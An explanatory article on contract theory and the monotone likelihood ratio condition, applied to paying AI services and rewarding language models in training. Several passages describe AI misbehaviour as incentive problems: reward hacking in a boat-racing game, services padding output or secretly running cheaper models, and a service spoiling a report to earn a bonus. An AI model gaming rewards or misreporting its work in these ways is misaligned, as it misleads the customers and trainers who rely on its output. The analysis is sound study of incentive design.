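# Output-based rewards and effort from AI agents: the monotone likelihood ratio condition and learned reward models

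## Paying for output when effort is hidden

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do work and choose how to do it. The principal sees the result but usually not the effort behind it. Effort takes time, money or computing power, so the agent would rather supply less than the principal wants. The usual remedy is to tie the reward to the result. Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies when that remedy works and what it costs. AI researchers have borrowed the theory because they face a similar problem. A customer pays an AI service for a report without knowing how the service produced it, and a training program gives a language model a point for a correct answer whether the model worked it out or guessed.

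Economists call the danger in such arrangements moral hazard. Rasmusen (2005), in *Moral Hazard*, traces the phrase to insurance and explains it as the risk of relying on an agent whom only morality restrains. Moral hazard concerns hidden actions and is mostly separate from adverse selection, in which the principal cannot tell whether the agent on offer is skilled.

### The hidden-action model

The standard model dates from around 1980, in work by Bengt Holmström and by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. First the principal announces a contract, which fixes a payment for each possible result. The agent then picks one action from a list and bears its cost. The action does not determine the result, only the probabilities of the various results. Finally the principal sees the result, never the action, and pays what the contract says. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction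 to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, use this example:

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of bad result (worth 0 to the principal) | Chance of middling result (worth 1) | Chance of good result (worth 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: moderate effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3: high effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

High effort produces 6 on average and costs 2, which leaves 4 for the two parties to divide. Moderate effort leaves 3 and no effort leaves nothing, so high effort is best for the pair together.

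Now suppose the principal offers 0 for a bad result, 1 for a middling one and 3 for a good one. Under moderate effort the agent expects to be paid 2 and keeps 1 after costs. Under high effort the expected payment rises to 8/3, but the agent keeps only 2/3. Moderate effort is therefore the best response for an agent who cares about expected income net of cost, and it leaves the principal with 2.

A contract is incentive compatible for an action when that action is a best response. Write $c_i$ for the cost of action $i$ and $T_i$ for the payment the agent expects from it, that is, each payment times its probability under action $i$, added up. The condition is then

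$$T_i - c_i \ge T_k - c_k \quad \text{for every other action } k.$$

In the example, the inequality requires the good result to pay at least 3 more than the middling one, because going from moderate to high effort moves a third of the probability from the middling result to the good one and costs the agent 1 more. The first contract had a gap of only 2. Dropping its payment of 1 for the middling result, which mostly rewarded moderate effort, gives the contract (0, 0, 3) and widens the gap to 3. The agent now keeps 1/2 on average under either level of effort, and by convention settles the tie in the principal's favour (a tiny increase in the top payment would also settle it). The principal expects to receive 6, pay 2.5 and keep 3.5. No contract does better for the principal here, even though this one never pays more than the first contract for any result.

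### Flat wages and negative payments

Under a flat wage every $T_i$ is the same, so the inequality holds only for the action that requires the least effort, and the agent takes the wage and does nothing. Rasmusen concludes that the principal, foreseeing this, offers a wage of zero. A higher flat wage does not increase effort, because the agent receives it whatever it does.

Hidden effort is a problem when output is noisy, because a lazy agent can get lucky and a diligent one can fail. If output tracked effort exactly, the principal could specify the output that the desired effort produces and pay only for that. As Rasmusen puts it, the principal's aim is "to reward input, not output", and output matters as far as it reveals the input.

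The model also assumes that payments cannot be negative, so the principal may pay the agent but may not charge the agent when things go badly. Economists call this limited liability. Without it, the principal could solve the problem in the table by selling the whole project to the agent for 4 and letting the agent keep whatever it yields, which amounts to payments of −4, −3 and 3. The agent would then get the full benefit of effort, choose high effort, and break even on average, while the principal would collect 4 for certain. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, regard this solution as trivial and unrealistic, since it puts all the risk on the party with less money. (The other common way to exclude it is to assume that the agent dislikes risk.) With limited liability, the agent still chooses high effort in this example, but the principal gets 3.5 instead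 of 4, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the agent as income above cost.

### How a language model gets its reward

A language model's policy corresponds to the agent's way of acting. The policy assigns a probability to each possible output, given a prompt, and is determined by the model's parameters, a large set of numbers. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, a training program samples outputs from the policy, scores each finished output, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

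The score can come from a verifier, a procedure that marks an output pass or fail. Test suites do this for code. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer in a marked box, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The program does not score the reasoning itself. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this kind of training to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The method became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

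For tasks with no answer key, developers often train a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs in place of human judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect data on which outputs people prefer and fit the reward model to those preferences. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Each score is a proxy score, which may differ from true quality, the value of the output to the principal. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats every reward as a proxy where no verifier exists, and warns that a model can then satisfy the reward without reasoning any better.

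A score still has to become a change in the parameters. One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the program samples a group of outputs and computes for each an advantage, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely, within a limit on how far a single update can push. If two outputs in a group of eight pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one passes, its advantage is about +2.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Reinforcement Learning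 with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out this weakness for any reward that gives most of a group the same score.

The formula also differs from contract theory. Adding 100 to every reward in a group, or multiplying every reward by 100, does not change the advantages, because they depend only on differences within the group relative to its spread. So limited liability has no counterpart under GRPO (the failures above got negative advantages although no reward was negative), and a trainer cannot strengthen a pass-or-fail incentive by raising the reward for a pass.

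Training of this kind usually includes a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a fixed reference model, a copy saved before the training. Each output has one probability under the current policy and another under the reference model. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over outputs from the current policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. Training maximizes expected reward minus this divergence multiplied by a chosen weight, $\beta$. The penalty is meant to prevent what Lambert calls over-optimization, in which the model learns too much from one reward and gets worse elsewhere.

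Developers can also use a reward model without changing any parameters. In best-of-N, a system draws N outputs for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Increasing N selects more strongly for a high proxy score, roughly as decreasing $\beta$ does in training.

### A paid service and a model in training

"Rewarding an AI agent" can therefore mean two quite different things, and arguments that hold for one often fail for the other.

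In the first case, a customer pays for an AI service that has its own costs. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model a service that privately decides which language model to run and how many tokens to spend (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and the usual unit of billing). The customer sees only the quality of the output, $q$, and pays a share $\alpha$ of its value. If the service spends $x$ tokens at a cost of $c$ each, it earns $\alpha q - cx$. The hidden-action model applies almost directly, since effort is the choice of model and tokens, and it costs the service real money.

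Current prices mostly don't depend on results. Sreenivas and Larson argue that under payment per token, a service gains by being wordy, overthinking easy problems, or quietly running a cheaper model than the customer supposes. A subscription is close to a flat wage, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, note that it can encourage a provider to lower quality to save money. They also concede that treating an AI agent as profit-seeking partly conflates the agent with the company that provides it. This seems mostly fine for a paid service, since the company sets the defaults and pays for the computing.

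In the second situation a developer trains a model, and the reward changes the model's parameters, with no payment or contract. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour "incentivized" only when the training signal locally raises its probability, which does not imply that the model thinks about rewards. The agent in contract theory compares all the actions available under the contract and chooses the best one, whereas a policy in training changes in small steps, based on outputs it has actually produced. If it never produces the high-effort solution, no reward for that solution can reinforce it, even if the inequality above favours it. Another objection is that effort carries no disutility for a model in training, which would make it unclear what the reward has to overcome.

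The same model can pass through both situations, first in its developer's training runs and later inside a service that customers pay for.

### From alignment to evidence of effort

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compared alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the principal-agent problem. They argued that a reward function, like a contract, cannot be written to cover every case. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system with the points in a boat-racing game, and the system collected points by circling the same targets without ever finishing the race. They also raised a "seemingly critical difference". Human agents have their own interests, whereas the designer chooses the AI's goal, so there might seem to be no conflict of interest for incentives to resolve. They replied that the designer chooses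 only the stated reward, and any gap between that reward and what people value recreates the conflict.

Several papers from 2026 also compare AI systems to agents in a principal-agent problem. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that an artificial agent, unlike a human one, has no inherent values, so its conflict with the principal comes from an incompletely specified objective. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the framework to systems in which one AI model delegates to others, often without access to their working context and reasoning.

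Much of this literature is about rewards that leave out something the principal cares about. Even when the reward is for exactly the right thing, there is a narrower question of when a high reward is good evidence of effort and when it is enough to produce effort.

In the table above, a good result is 5/3 times as likely under high effort as under moderate effort, while a middling result is only a third as likely, so better results point to more effort. (The monotone likelihood ratio condition requires this pattern across all results and all pairs of effort levels.) The contract (0, 1, 3) also pays more for better results, but the agent still stops at moderate effort because the difference in pay is too small to cover the cost of the extra effort.

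By contrast, a large enough bonus can induce effort even when a single success is almost no evidence of it. Suppose effort costs 1 and raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%. A bonus of 100 for success makes effort just worthwhile for a paid agent, but the principal then pays 51 on average for effort that cost 1. A trainer who uses GRPO with a pass-or-fail verifier can't strengthen the incentive by raising the bonus, because bonuses of 1 and 100 produce the same update.

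## The monotone likelihood ratio condition

The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under high effort divided by its probability under low effort. A ratio above 1 is evidence of high effort, a ratio below 1 is evidence of low effort, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. The monotone likelihood ratio condition holds when this ratio never falls as the result gets better. (Economists mostly write MLRP, with P for "property".)

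### The definition

Number the possible results from worst to best, and write $f(j \mid e)$ for the probability of result $j$ under effort $e$. The condition is that, for every pair of effort levels $e < e'$ and every pair of results $j < k$,

$$\frac{f(j \mid e')}{f(j \mid e)} \le \frac{f(k \mid e')}{f(k \mid e)}.$$

The actions in a contract may just be items on a list, so "more effort" has to be defined. Some actions also make some results impossible, which puts zeros in the likelihood ratios. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) counts the costlier of two actions as the higher effort. It compares only results that at least one of the two actions can produce, and the ratio is infinite where only the costlier action can produce the result. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (Zou, 2025) avoids dividing by zero by cross-multiplying,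 which turns the condition into $f(j \mid e')\,f(k \mid e) \le f(j \mid e)\,f(k \mid e')$.

The three-action table in the previous section passes this test. As shown there, the ratio rises when high effort is compared with moderate effort. The bad result is left out of that comparison because neither action can produce it. When either action is compared with no effort, the ratio is zero for the bad result and infinite for the other two.

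When there are only two results, the condition requires that the chance of the better result not fall as effort rises. A pass-or-fail verifier therefore satisfies it if extra effort never lowers the pass rate.

### Ten tests

Suppose an agent writes a program and the principal runs 10 independent tests on it. The program passes each test with probability 0.6 under low effort and 0.8 under high effort. The likelihood ratio for $k$ passes is

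$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.6}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.4}\right)^{10-k}.$$

| Passes | Probability under low effort | Probability under high effort | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.1% | 2.6% | 0.13 |
| 6 | 25.1% | 8.8% | 0.35 |
| 7 | 21.5% | 20.1% | 0.94 |
| 8 | 12.1% | 30.2% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 4.0% | 26.8% | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 10.7% | 17.8 |

Turning one failure into a pass multiplies the likelihood ratio by 8/3, so the ratio rises with the score and the condition holds. The ratio is below 1 at 7 passes and above 1 at 8, so 8 is the lowest score that is evidence of high effort. A score of 7 is very faint evidence of low effort, even though it is above the low-effort average of 6. A score of 8 is still far from proof of high effort, since a low-effort agent gets 8 or more about 17% of the time.

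The same calculation works for any two pass rates $p < p'$. Each extra pass multiplies the ratio by $p'(1-p)/[p(1-p')]$, which is greater than 1, so a count of independent passes satisfies the condition for every pair of effort levels. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, where they design payments for AI coding services. They take the success rates of six OpenAI models on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and assume that each model passes tests independently at its own rate. The number of tests passed is then binomial, so the condition holds.

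Independence matters a good deal here. Suppose the testing machine crashes in 5% of runs, whatever the agent did, and records 0 passes. Nearly all zeros then come from crashes, so a score of 0 has a ratio of about 0.998, while a score of 1 has a ratio of about 0.003. The condition fails, and a 0 is more favorable evidence about effort than a 7. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example with the same structure, in which three results, from worst to best, have probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) under low effort and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) under high effort. The ratios are therefore 1, 1/2 and 3/2. In their story, the market adopts a rival technology with probability 1/3, and sales then collapse however hard the agent worked. The worst result is therefore uninformative about effort, and only the middle one is evidence of shirking.

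### Good news, whatever the prior

How confident a principal should be after seeing 8 passes depends on what the principal believed beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds, the probability of high effort divided by the probability of low effort:

$$\frac{P(\text{high} \mid x)}{P(\text{low} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{low})} \times \frac{f(x \mid \text{high})}{f(x \mid \text{low})}.$$

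A principal who starts at 50% ends at 48% after 7 passes, 71% after 8 and 95% after 10. One who starts at 10% ends at 9%, 22% and 66% after the same numbers of passes. Both rank the scores in the same order because each one's prior odds multiply every likelihood ratio by the same number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, generalised this observation in a theorem. He called one result more favourable than another if, for every prior belief that leaves some doubt about effort, it shifts belief further towards higher effort. With many possible effort levels, this means that the probability of effort above any cut-off is at least as high after the first result as after the second, and strictly higher for some cut-off. Milgrom proved that better results are always more favourable exactly when the likelihood ratio rises at every step, which is the strict version of the condition. Liang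 (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the matching result for the ordinary version, which allows ties.

The proof compares an effort level above a cut-off with one at or below it. Under the condition, the likelihood of a result at the higher level, divided by its likelihood at the lower level, is at least as high for the better of two results as for the worse. This inequality still holds when the likelihoods are summed over all levels above the cut-off and over all levels at or below it, weighted by their prior probabilities. The ratio of the two sums is the posterior odds that effort exceeded the cut-off, so those odds are at least as high after the better result. Conversely, if for some pair of effort levels the likelihood ratio is lower for a better result than for a worse one, a principal who thinks those two levels equally likely, and has ruled out all others,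 will think the higher level less likely after the better result.

The words "every prior" matter once there are three or more effort levels. As Liang points out, better results can be good news under one prior even when the condition fails, but only the condition guarantees this under every prior. Suppose a verifier passes 20% of outputs made with no effort, 90% of those made with moderate effort and 80% of those made with high effort, perhaps because thorough work sometimes fails a badly written test. If a principal considers all three levels equally likely, a pass is good news, because the probability of high effort is 42% after a pass and 18% after a failure. If the principal already knows that the agent made at least a moderate effort, and considers moderate and high equally likely, the probability of high effort is 47% after a pass and 67% after a failure.

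Even when more effort always improves the result, a better result can be evidence of less effort. Milgrom gives an example in which effort lies between 0 and 0.9, and profit equals effort plus a windfall of 1 that arrives half the time. An agent with a profit of 1.0 must have received the windfall and made no effort, while an agent with a profit of 0.1 must have made an effort of 0.1.

Milgrom also showed that coarse reporting preserves the ordering. If a principal learns only that the result fell in some range, a higher range is still better news. In the ten-test example, a report of "at least 8 passes" does not distinguish 8 passes from 10, but it has a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with about 0.39 for "at most 7".

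### Continuous results

For results on a continuous scale, $f$ is a density and the inequality stays the same. If effort is continuous too, small changes in effort are enough to check the condition. Milgrom proved that it holds exactly when

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial e}\ln f(x \mid e) = \frac{f_e(x \mid e)}{f(x \mid e)}$$

never falls as $x$ rises, at every level of effort ($f_e$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to effort). The expression is the proportional change in the likelihood of result $x$ when effort goes up slightly. The likelihood ratio between two distant effort levels accumulates these small changes:

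$$\ln\frac{f(x \mid e')}{f(x \mid e)} = \int_{e}^{e'} \frac{f_e(x \mid s)}{f(x \mid s)}\,ds.$$

If each small change is larger for better results, so is the total. For a normal distribution with mean $e$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the derivative is $(x-e)/\sigma^2$, a straight line rising in $x$. (Holmström's 1979 formula for optimal pay contains the same derivative.)

Many textbook distributions satisfy the condition. Milgrom lists the normal, exponential and Poisson distributions when effort raises the mean, and the uniform distribution from 0 to $e$ when effort raises $e$. The uniform case satisfies only the version that allows ties. If low effort gives results spread evenly from 0 to 6 and high effort gives results spread evenly from 0 to 8, the ratio is 0.75 up to 6 and infinite from 6 to 8.

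A more general reason covers several of these at once. In a one-parameter exponential family, the density has the form

$$f(x \mid e) = h(x)\,\exp\big(\eta(e)\,T(x) - A(e)\big),$$

so the likelihood ratio depends on $x$ only through $\exp\{[\eta(e') - \eta(e)]\,T(x)\}$. If $\eta$ rises with effort, the ratio rises with $T(x)$. For the ten tests, $T$ is the number of passes and $\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds of passing one test. Those odds are 4 under high effort and 1.5 under low effort, and dividing them gives the 8/3 found above.

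$T(x)$ may not rank results the way the principal does. Suppose effort makes work more consistent as well as better on average, so that results are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 under low effort, and mean 1 and standard deviation 1 under high effort. A result of 1 is then 2.3 times as likely under high effort as under low effort, but a result of 4, which the principal prefers, is about six times as likely under low effort.

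### Effort plus noise

The most common model is $x = e + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution at every effort level, so more effort only shifts the results upwards. Zou and Liang both state that the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds in this model exactly when the noise density is log-concave, which means that the slope of its logarithm never increases.

To see why, write $g$ for the noise density. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is $\ln g(x - e') - \ln g(x - e)$. Its slope in $x$ is the slope of $\ln g$ at $x - e'$ minus the slope of $\ln g$ at $x - e$, a point further to the right. So the ratio never falls, whatever the gap between $e$ and $e'$, exactly when the slope of $\ln g$ never increases from left to right.

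Normal, logistic, exponential and uniform noise are all log-concave. *Midterm Review* (2026), a model of hidden effort, uses normal noise, and working raises average output by $h$. It inverts the likelihood ratio, putting shirking in the numerator, so the ratio at output $y$ is $\exp(h/2 - y)$. This ratio falls steadily as output rises, and output is neutral evidence at $h/2$, midway between the averages for shirking and working.

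Liang names the Pareto and Cauchy distributions as exceptions. Cauchy noise has the density $1/[\pi(1+\varepsilon^2)]$, a symmetric hump with tails so heavy that it has no mean. If high effort shifts results up by 2, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{1 + x^2}{1 + (x-2)^2}.$$

| Result | Ratio with normal noise (standard deviation 1) | Ratio with Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
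| 2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | about 3,000 | 2.6 |
| 10 | about 66 million | 1.55 |
| 100 | about 10^86 | 1.04 |

With Cauchy noise the ratio peaks at about 5.8, for a result near 2.4, and then sinks back to 1. A result of 100 is almost certainly a huge stroke of luck, and such luck is about equally likely whether the agent worked or not. The same happens at the bottom, where a disastrous result is only weak evidence of shirking. Effort is just as useful as before, in that it still raises the chance of exceeding any threshold, but the very best results no longer reveal it. (The errors of learned reward models can be heavy-tailed too, which is one reason this case matters for AI.)

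Additive noise can break the condition even without heavy tails. Liang describes an example from Lagziel and Lehrer in which a referee grades papers for an editor. The grade is right 80% of the time, two steps too high 10% of the time and two steps too low 10% of the time. If the editor publishes only the top-rated 5% of papers, their average quality is close to B+. Lowering the bar to admit the top 13% raises the average to A−. Excellent papers are so rare that many of the highest grades go to decent papers the referee overrated.

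Chambers and Healy prove that for any uncertain quantity with a bounded range, there is some noise that is symmetric, single-peaked, bounded and zero on average, under which some higher reading is strictly worse news than a lower one. Noise can therefore have all these properties and still violate the condition. The theorem also appears in Liang's notes.

### Ranking results by their evidence

The condition depends on how the results are ordered, and someone has to choose that order. With only two effort levels, sorting the results by their likelihood ratios always works. In the example with ratios 1, 1/2 and 3/2, this means putting the middle result last. With Cauchy noise, it means ranking a result of 2.4 above a result of 100. More generally, Milgrom proved that if, for any two results, one is more favourable than the other or both are equally informative, then a single number can summarize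 each result without losing information about effort, and that number satisfies the strict condition.

Li and Yang (2020), in *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, built a theory of performance ratings on this ordering. Their motivating case is a call centre that uses software to turn recorded conversations into ratings such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The principal can sort the raw data into categories in any way, but finer sorting costs more. Each data point $\omega$ gets a value

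$$Z(\omega) = 1 - \frac{p_0(\omega)}{p_1(\omega)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are its densities under high and low effort. $Z$ rises with the likelihood ratio and equals zero when the data point is uninformative. Li and Yang showed that the best system cuts the range of $Z$ into intervals and pays more for higher ones. In one worked case, $Z$ is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2 under high effort and the agent's utility is the square root of the wage. With two ratings, the cut then falls at 1/6, so the agent gets the better rating a third of the time even when working hard.

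Ratings designed in this way satisfy the strict condition, because merging two categories with equal average values of $Z$ saves money without weakening the incentive. But Li and Yang note that any rating system satisfies the weak condition once its categories are sorted by their evidence.

With two effort levels, the condition can fail only when results have already been ranked by something other than the evidence they give of effort, such as their value to the principal or the score a reward model assigns. It fails when that ranking disagrees with the ranking by evidence. Saig and colleagues found a simple case. One of their easily checked signals is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. GPT-4o Mini tends to write longer answers than GPT-4o, although it costs less to run, so the condition fails if a long answer counts as the better result. For these two models, the condition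 would hold if the short answer counted as better, but the principal would need to know how each model behaves to make that change, and a principal who already pays by length may not know.

With three or more effort levels, there may be no single ordering of outcomes that works for every pair of levels. The earlier verifier passes 20% of outputs at no effort, 90% at moderate effort and 80% at high effort. A pass is therefore evidence of moderate effort over either no effort or high effort, so it should rank above a failure when comparing moderate effort with none, but below a failure when comparing moderate effort with high.

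Li and Yang handle several actions by giving each data point a separate $Z$ for every less costly action the agent might take instead. The best rating then depends on a weighted sum of these values, with larger weights on the deviations that tempt the agent more. This produces a single ranking, but the ranking depends on the agent's costs as well as the evidence, and the approach assumes that some contract can induce the desired effort. No contract can induce high effort with the 20-90-80 verifier if each step up in effort costs the agent more. The principal would have to pay more for a failure than for a pass to keep the agent from dropping to moderate effort, but more for a pass than for a failure to keep it from dropping to no effort.

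## What the condition settles about pay, and what it does not

Output-based pay can usually still induce effort when the monotone likelihood ratio condition fails, although the 20-90-80 verifier might suggest otherwise. Even when the condition holds, a principal sometimes can't induce a particular level of effort. A weaker property is enough to ensure that every reward that rises with the result favours effort. The condition matters more for the shape of the cheapest contract, and it also helps to show that a contract that deters slightly lower effort deters much lower effort too.

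### Whether any contract can induce effort

Suppose the agent has only two actions, low and high effort, which produce different distributions of results. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so at least one result is more likely under high effort. The principal can promise a bonus for that result and nothing for the others. If high effort raises the chance of the result by $d$ and costs the agent $c$ more, a bonus of $c/d$ is enough. This works for any difference between the distributions, however the results are ranked, though a small difference makes effort expensive to induce.

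With more than two actions, a difference in their distributions of results may not be enough for a contract to induce the intended one. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz found the exact condition in 1991. As Dütting and colleagues state it, a contract can induce an action if and only if no random mix of the other actions produces the same distribution of results at a lower average cost. If such a mix exists, then under any contract it earns the same average pay as the intended action and costs less, so at least one action in the mix must be better for the agent. Conversely, the search for the cheapest contract that induces the action is a linear program, and when it has no solution, its dual program yields such a mix.

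The 20-90-80 verifier fails this test. An agent that makes no effort one time in seven and a moderate effort otherwise makes less effort than an agent that always makes a high effort, yet both pass 80% of the time.

The monotone likelihood ratio condition doesn't guarantee that a contract can induce every level of effort either. Suppose the pass rates are 20%, 30% and 80%, and the three levels of effort cost 0, 1 and 2. More effort always raises the pass rate, so the condition holds. But no contract can induce moderate effort, because the bonus for a pass would have to be at least 10 to make moderate effort worthwhile, and any bonus above 2 makes the agent prefer high effort to moderate. The condition does guarantee that the principal can induce the highest effort on the list, provided that this effort gives a different distribution of results from every other action. The best result is then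 strictly more likely under the highest effort than under any other, so a large enough bonus for that result works.

### Rewards that rise with the result

In practice, a principal often already has a reward, such as a score or a share of revenue, and knows only that it never falls as the result improves. Such a reward favours effort if the agent expects at least as much reward from high effort as from low effort, before subtracting the cost of effort.

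The exact condition for this is first-order stochastic dominance, which holds when high effort makes the chance of reaching any given level of result at least as large as low effort does. We can treat the reward as a base payment plus steps, each of which the agent receives for reaching some level. Expected pay is then the base plus each step multiplied by the chance of reaching its level. If high effort lowers none of those chances, it can't lower expected pay. If it lowers even one, a reward with a single step at that level pays less on average for high effort than for low. *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems* (Kirkegaard, 2017) uses the same equivalence to check whether a contract that deters small changes in effort also deters large ones.

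The monotone likelihood ratio condition implies stochastic dominance. The likelihood ratio averages 1 when weighted by the low-effort probabilities, so a ratio that never falls as results improve must start at or below 1 and end at or above it. High effort therefore shifts probability from lower results to higher ones. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) note in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* that the two properties are equivalent when there are only two possible results. With three, stochastic dominance can hold even when the monotone likelihood ratio condition fails.

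Suppose a customer buys research reports from an AI service and grades each one 0 for useless, 1 for sound or 2 for outstanding. Careful work mostly turns reports that would have been useless into sound ones, while outstanding reports depend more on luck.

| Grade | Probability under low effort | Probability under high effort | Likelihood ratio | Chance of at least this grade, low effort | Chance of at least this grade, high effort |
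|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

High effort raises the chances of reaching grade 1 and of reaching grade 2, so dominance holds. But the likelihood ratio falls from 2.4 at grade 1 to 1.2 at grade 2, so the monotone likelihood ratio condition fails.

### The cheapest contract in the three-grade example

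Suppose high effort costs the service 1 more than low effort, and the customer values the improvement enough to want it. The service cares only about expected income, and payments can't be negative. Each contract below pays just enough to make high effort a best response.

| Contract | Pay for grades 0, 1, 2 | Expected pay under high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for grade 1 only | 0, 2.86, 0 | 1.71 |
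| Pass mark at grade 1 | 0, 2.50, 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Pay proportional to the grade | 0, 2.22, 4.44 | 2.67 |
| Bonus for grade 2 only | 0, 0, 20 | 6.00 |

All four contracts are incentive compatible, so the monotone likelihood ratio condition is not necessary for incentive compatibility. Its failure affects which contract is cheapest. The cheapest here is the first, which pays nothing for an outstanding report.

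Grade 1 is the cheapest place to put the bonus because it is the grade a low-effort agent is least likely to get, relative to a high-effort one. If a bonus on some grade adds 1 to a high-effort agent's expected pay, it adds 1 divided by that grade's likelihood ratio to a low-effort agent's. The incentive is the difference between the two, so it is largest for the grade with the highest ratio. Dütting and colleagues give putting the bonus on that grade as the general solution for two actions, a risk-neutral agent and limited liability. When the monotone likelihood ratio condition holds, the best result has the highest ratio, so the bonus goes there and the odd feature of the first contract disappears.

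The first contract also gives a service that has produced an outstanding report a reason to reduce it to a sound one before delivery, since a sound report earns 2.86 and an outstanding one earns nothing. If the service could do this for free, it would still make a high effort, but the customer would pay 2.57 on average, more than under the pass mark, and would never receive an outstanding report. The pass mark is therefore the better choice for a customer who can't rule out such spoiling.

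People seem reluctant to write contracts that pay less for a better result. Flannery and Roberts (2018), in *The Use of Non-monotonic Contracts in a Single Period Game*, gave laboratory subjects a similar problem. High effort cost the agent 12 and turned a 75% chance of low profit into a 75% chance of medium profit, while the chance of high profit was 25% either way. In theory, the principal did best by paying 16 for medium profit and nothing otherwise. That contract had an expected return of 27, compared with 23 for paying 16 for both medium and high profit and 21 for paying nothing. Yet principals offered more for medium than for high profit only 15% of the time when the agent was a person, and 33% of the time when it was a computer that maximized its income. Concern about how people would react explains part of the reluctance, but most principals avoided these contracts even with computer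 agents. Human agents also often worked hard for pay that only covered their costs, so the theoretically best contract had less of an advantage in practice than in theory.

### The pay formula for an agent who dislikes risk

A contract that pays for only one result exposes the agent to a lot of risk. If the agent dislikes risk, the principal has to compensate the agent for it and does better by spreading the pay over several results. Holmström (1979) derived how pay should then vary with the result in *Moral hazard and observability*, building on earlier work by James Mirrlees.

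Let the agent choose effort $e$ on a continuous scale at a cost $c(e)$, and get utility $u(w)$ from a wage $w$, where each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last. In the simplest case the principal is risk neutral and chooses a wage $w(x)$ for every result $x$ to maximize the expected value of $x - w(x)$, subject to two constraints:

$$\int u(w(x))\,f(x \mid e)\,dx - c(e) \ge \bar U, \qquad \int u(w(x))\,f_e(x \mid e)\,dx = c'(e).$$

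The inequality ensures that the agent gets at least $\bar U$, the amount it could get elsewhere. The equation ensures that a tiny change in effort brings the agent no gain. The constraints have multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which measure how much the principal would gain if each constraint were slightly easier to satisfy.

Now raise the wage for one particular result $x$ by a small amount. This costs the principal $f$ per unit on average. It also adds $u'(w)f$ to the agent's expected utility, which is worth $\lambda u'(w) f$ to the principal, and $u'(w) f_e$ to the incentive, which is worth $\mu u'(w) f_e$. At the best contract the cost and the gains balance, so $f = \lambda u'(w) f + \mu u'(w) f_e$. Dividing by $u'(w)f$ gives

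$$\frac{1}{u'(w(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_e(x \mid e)}{f(x \mid e)}.$$

The left side is the amount of money it takes to give the agent one more unit of utility. That amount increases with the wage, so a larger right side means higher pay.

The term $\lambda$ is the same for every result, so on its own it would give a flat wage, which is the best way to share risk when the principal is risk neutral. The last fraction is the proportional change in the likelihood of $x$ when effort goes up slightly, as in the previous section. It averages zero over all results, so the contract pays more than the flat wage for results that extra effort makes more likely and less for results that extra effort makes less likely. The multiplier $\mu$ sets how far pay departs from the flat wage. Holmström proved that $\mu$ is positive whenever effort improves results in the sense of stochastic dominance.

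When $\mu$ is positive, pay never falls as the result improves if and only if $f_e/f$, evaluated at the effort the principal wants, never falls as the result improves. The monotone likelihood ratio condition requires this of $f_e/f$ at every level of effort.

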